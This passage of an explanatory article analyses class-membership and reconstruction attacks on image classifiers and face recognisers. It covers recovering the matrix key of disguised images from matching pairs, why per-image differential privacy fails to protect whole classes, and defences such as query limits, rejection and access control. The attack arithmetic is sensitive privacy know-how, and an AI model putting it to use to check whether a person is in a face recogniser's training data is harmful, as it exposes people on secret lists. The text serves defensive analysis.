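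For small blocks that haven't been shuffled, the provider may be able to work out the matrix from the disguised images alone. Over a large collection of photographs, two vertically neighbouring pixels have almost the same average brightness, say 120 each. The matrix in the example turns the column (120, 120) into (−24, 168). A provider who averages the disguised columns at that position over all images would get roughly this result, and could calculate the angle from it. That would leave two candidates, a rotation and a reflection, which differ only in swapping the two pixels. This is a calculation rather than a reported attack, but it suggests that the settings for objects and faces were much weaker than the number of possible keys implies.

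With a matching pair of images, the attack is simpler still. If there is no noise, the attacker multiplies the disguised block by the inverse of the original one:

R = (RX)X⁻¹

For the block above, this gives 0.6, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 exactly. One pair is enough at every position where the original block has an inverse, which blocks of a single colour do not. With noise, the attacker needs more pairs and estimates the matrix by linear regression. A class attacker could then disguise their own photographs and query the network as usual.

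*A Comparative Study of Image Disguising Methods for Confidential Outsourced Learning* (Sharma, 2022) ranks image disguising methods by how much attacker knowledge they withstand. The matrix method is secure only at the first level of attacker knowledge. Encrypting each block with AES, a standard cipher, is also secure at the second level, but may reduce accuracy more.

*Secure-by-Disguise* (Rojas, He and colleagues, July 2026) reported better results for the matrix method, this time on medical images. For classifying breast tissue, the matrix method lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, by about 10%. With AES, the networks did little better than guessing. Outlining a polyp in a colonoscopy image was much harder, and the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one fell from about 0.92 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

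The researchers then gave an attacker up to 100 matching pairs and used regression to estimate the matrices. A network trained on the original breast images couldn't recognise the reconstructions. Its F1 score was about 0.50, no better than guessing, with up to three pairs, and fell to about 0.45 with 100.

This result is hard to reconcile with the algebra. Without noise, one suitable pair should give the exact matrix, and more pairs should never make the estimate worse. Rojas and colleagues suggest that larger and more complex images make the matrices harder to estimate. But each position has its own small matrix, so a larger image adds regressions without making each one harder. Something else may have spoiled the reconstructions, such as rounding or cutting off values like −130 that don't fit an ordinary image format. The researchers say the behaviour needs further investigation. Until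 someone explains it, an owner should assume that leaked pairs reveal the key.

The study tested only reconstruction, not class-membership attacks, which require less. A class-membership attacker only has to disguise their own pictures well enough for the network to recognise them, and doesn't need to recover a readable picture.

InstaHide, a rival method, mixes each private image with other images and flips the signs of random pixels. Its inventors published 5,000 scrambled versions of 100 images as a challenge. According to *a privacy threat revealed*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, other researchers found an approximate solution in under an hour, and the inventors accepted it. Someone who can reconstruct the training images can see which classes they belong to without a class-membership attack.

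### What differential privacy promises

Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition of differential privacy. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in exactly one entry, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

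In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failures. The usual training method is DP-SGD, which limits how much each image can change the weights in one step and adds random noise to the images' combined contribution.

Differential privacy works well against membership inference. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most 0.27% of members, whatever method it uses.

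But a class contains many images. Suppose D contains m images of Alice and D′ contains m images of somebody else instead. To get from one to the other, one replaces the images one at a time, and each replacement can multiply the probability by e^ε. Ignoring δ, after m replacements the bound is

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^(mε) Pr[M(D′) in S]

CIFAR-10 has 5000 training images per class. If a model is trained with ε-differential privacy at ε = 2 for each image, the guarantee allows the removal of a whole class to change the probability of any output by a factor of up to e^10,000, a number with more than 4,300 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound rules out practically nothing. To limit the factor for the whole class to e², the model's owner would need an ε of 0.0004 for each image.

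Small classes get more protection. If the training set has five photographs of a person and ε is 0.2, the factor for removing all five is only about 2.7. For the 52 photographs of Jacques Chirac in Labeled Faces in the Wild, it is about 4 × 10²² even with ε = 1.

A useless bound means only that differential privacy doesn't rule out a successful attack. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how accurate the private model is, as Sharma and Chen argued.

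Private models have become much more accurate since 2019. In *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) randomise the network's output probabilities during training instead of adding noise to the weight updates. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) compares several private ways of fine-tuning networks whose ImageNet pretraining was not private. The table gives the normalised concentration of a typical trained class, calculated from the CIFAR-10 accuracies by assuming that errors are evenly spread.

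| CIFAR-10 network | ε | Accuracy | Estimated concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Chen, unprotected | – | 93.4% | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuned with SPARTA, the best of the private methods for this network | 8 | 93.75% | 0.87 |
| Rao and colleagues | 4 | 88.17% | 0.75 |
| Rao and colleagues | 1 | 82.96% | 0.66 |
| DP-SGD from scratch | 1 | 56.4% | 0.27 |

The fine-tuned private network would give a class attacker about as clear a signal as the unprotected network from 2019. Only the last network might hide which classes it was trained on, since many untrained classes could also reach 0.27. But few owners would want a ten-label classifier that is wrong 44% of the time.

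Another drawback of Rao and colleagues' method is that it protects the images but treats the labels as public, which partly explains its accuracy. It therefore would not protect the list of classes for an owner who needs to keep that list secret.

These figures are also of little use for judging the systems where privacy matters most. Mokhtari and colleagues question whether progress on everyday objects carries over to medical images, which look very different from most of the public pictures available for pretraining. Small data sets are also hard to protect, and many face recognisers have only a few dozen photographs of each person. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs training images from networks fine-tuned on little data, which DP-SGD could stop only by severely reducing accuracy.

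### Definitions that cover a whole class

Other privacy definitions let the owner name the secret directly. In the Pufferfish framework, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced in 2014, the owner lists the statements to protect, such as "Bob has cancer" (an example from *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, 2026). The owner also lists the pairs of statements that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and the plausible ways the data could have arisen.

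*Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) explains how the guarantee limits what an attacker can learn. If δ is 0, seeing the result can raise or lower the odds that Alice was in the training set by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 1, an attacker who starts with even odds can end up at most 73% sure either way, regardless of how many photographs of her there were.

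This is the right promise for a class-membership attack, but a face recogniser can't keep it and still recognise Alice. Suppose the recogniser has ten labels, and the owner wants to hide whether person 7 is Alice or somebody else. If Alice is absent and the ten people are a random selection from everyone else, a photograph of her gets the label 7 with an average probability of one in ten. The guarantee allows this probability to be at most e^ε times as high when she is present:

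accuracy on Alice ≤ e^ε / 10

With ε = 1 and ten people, the recogniser could identify her correctly at most 27% of the time. With a thousand people, the limit would be 0.27%. The 2019 argument that useful private models leak their classes can therefore be proved when the privacy guarantee covers the whole class.

Definitions of this kind are more promising when the secret is incidental to the model's purpose. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, want to hide properties of a whole data set, such as the mortality rate in a hospital, or of the population behind it. Michelle Chen (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, tested noise designed to hide such properties. The noise made a property inference attack less effective and left the results much more useful than a crude version of group privacy did. A hospital can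 publish useful results while obscuring its mortality rate, but a face recogniser can't hide whether it recognises a face, because that is the service it provides.

### Removing names, hiding confidence and limiting queries

Cheaper defences leave the training alone and change what users can see.

Removing the label names does not stop the class attack or adaptive domain inference, since both work on numbered outputs. It still gives the owner some protection, because an outsider can no longer read the whole list of classes and has to test each candidate class.

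An owner can also return only the top label. The basic class attack still works under this defence, which removes only refinements such as averaging confidence vectors. It is a greater obstacle to attacks that need the probabilities. But Gu and Chen point out that an attacker may be able to construct substitute confidence vectors from label-only answers, so even their search might still work with more effort.

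A limit on queries is more useful against a broad search than against a test of one person. Suppose a recogniser labels 90% of a trained person's photographs correctly, and an attacker submits ten photographs and requires at least eight to share a label. If the errors are independent, a trained person passes about 93% of the time. A stranger whose most common label gets 25% of the photographs, with the rest widely spread, passes less than once in a thousand attempts. The attacker needs only ten queries, which look just like normal use. (More queries would not help with a lookalike.)

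To test 100,000 people in this way, the attacker would need a million queries. At 1,000 queries a day, this would take almost three years, unless the attacker opened many accounts. Under the same limit, the adaptive search's 40,000 queries would take 40 days, and the GAN method would be impractical. Limiting queries therefore makes sense for owners who worry about someone searching a whole population, but it would hardly slow an attacker who only wants to test one colleague.

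### Rejecting unfamiliar pictures

A network that can answer "unknown" instead of forcing every picture into a label is safer in many ways. For example, it can help keep a door from opening for a stranger who slightly resembles an employee. One might hope that it also stops the class attack, which relies on the network having to label every picture the attacker submits.

Letting the recogniser reject photographs can make the attack much easier. Suppose it accepts 95% of the photographs of people it trained on and 5% of the photographs of strangers. One accepted photograph then multiplies the odds that the person was in the training set by 19, so an attacker who started at 50% is now 95% sure, without needing a histogram. A network that could not reject photographs would have given some label either way, and the attacker would have needed several photographs to interpret it.

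The adaptive search by Gu and Chen already uses an entropy threshold to decide which pictures count as recognised. An owner who rejects pictures above a similar threshold does this step for the attacker, and can use the training data to choose a better threshold.

Returning a random label for unfamiliar pictures would be no better, because the histograms of strangers would become almost perfectly flat while those of trained people would keep their tall bars. To confuse the attacker, the owner would have to give each stranger one consistent label, so that strangers' histograms looked like those of trained people. But if the recogniser controlled a door, the door would then open to everyone.

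Rejections can still help the owner detect an attacker who tests thousands of people, because most of those people won't be in the training set and the attacker will get far more rejections than an ordinary user. But an attacker who tests one person and gets a positive answer may never cause a rejection.

### Deciding who may ask

If a classifier recognises a class, its responses can reveal this to anyone who can query it. Similar classes sometimes make the result ambiguous, but an owner can't rely on that, and better training may remove some of the ambiguity. An owner can more reliably control who is allowed to query the classifier.

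For a police recogniser, the most effective defence may be to require an ordinary login and record every query. Outsiders then can't run the attack, but an officer with access still can. Image disguising similarly restricts access to people who hold the key or can use software that holds it.

Encrypted computation reveals even less to the provider. The owner can send encrypted pictures to a model that processes them without decrypting them, but Gu and Chen consider such methods still too computationally demanding to deploy. Special hardware that shields a computation from the machine's operator is faster, but it can leak information through side channels such as timing. Neither method hides the result from the person entitled to receive it, so an attacker in that position gets the same label histogram as before.

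An owner who must let everyone query the classifier could still try to make a positive result less informative by training on extra people. For example, police with a secret list of 100 people in a city of a million could train the recogniser on those people and 10,000 randomly chosen residents. It would then recognise everyone on the list and about 1% of everyone else. A positive result for a random resident would mean only a 1% chance that they are on the list, but an attacker who already thought a person was 50% likely to be on it would become 99% sure. To keep this attacker below about 67%, the police would have to add half the city to the training set, and a negative result would still show that a person is probably not on the list.
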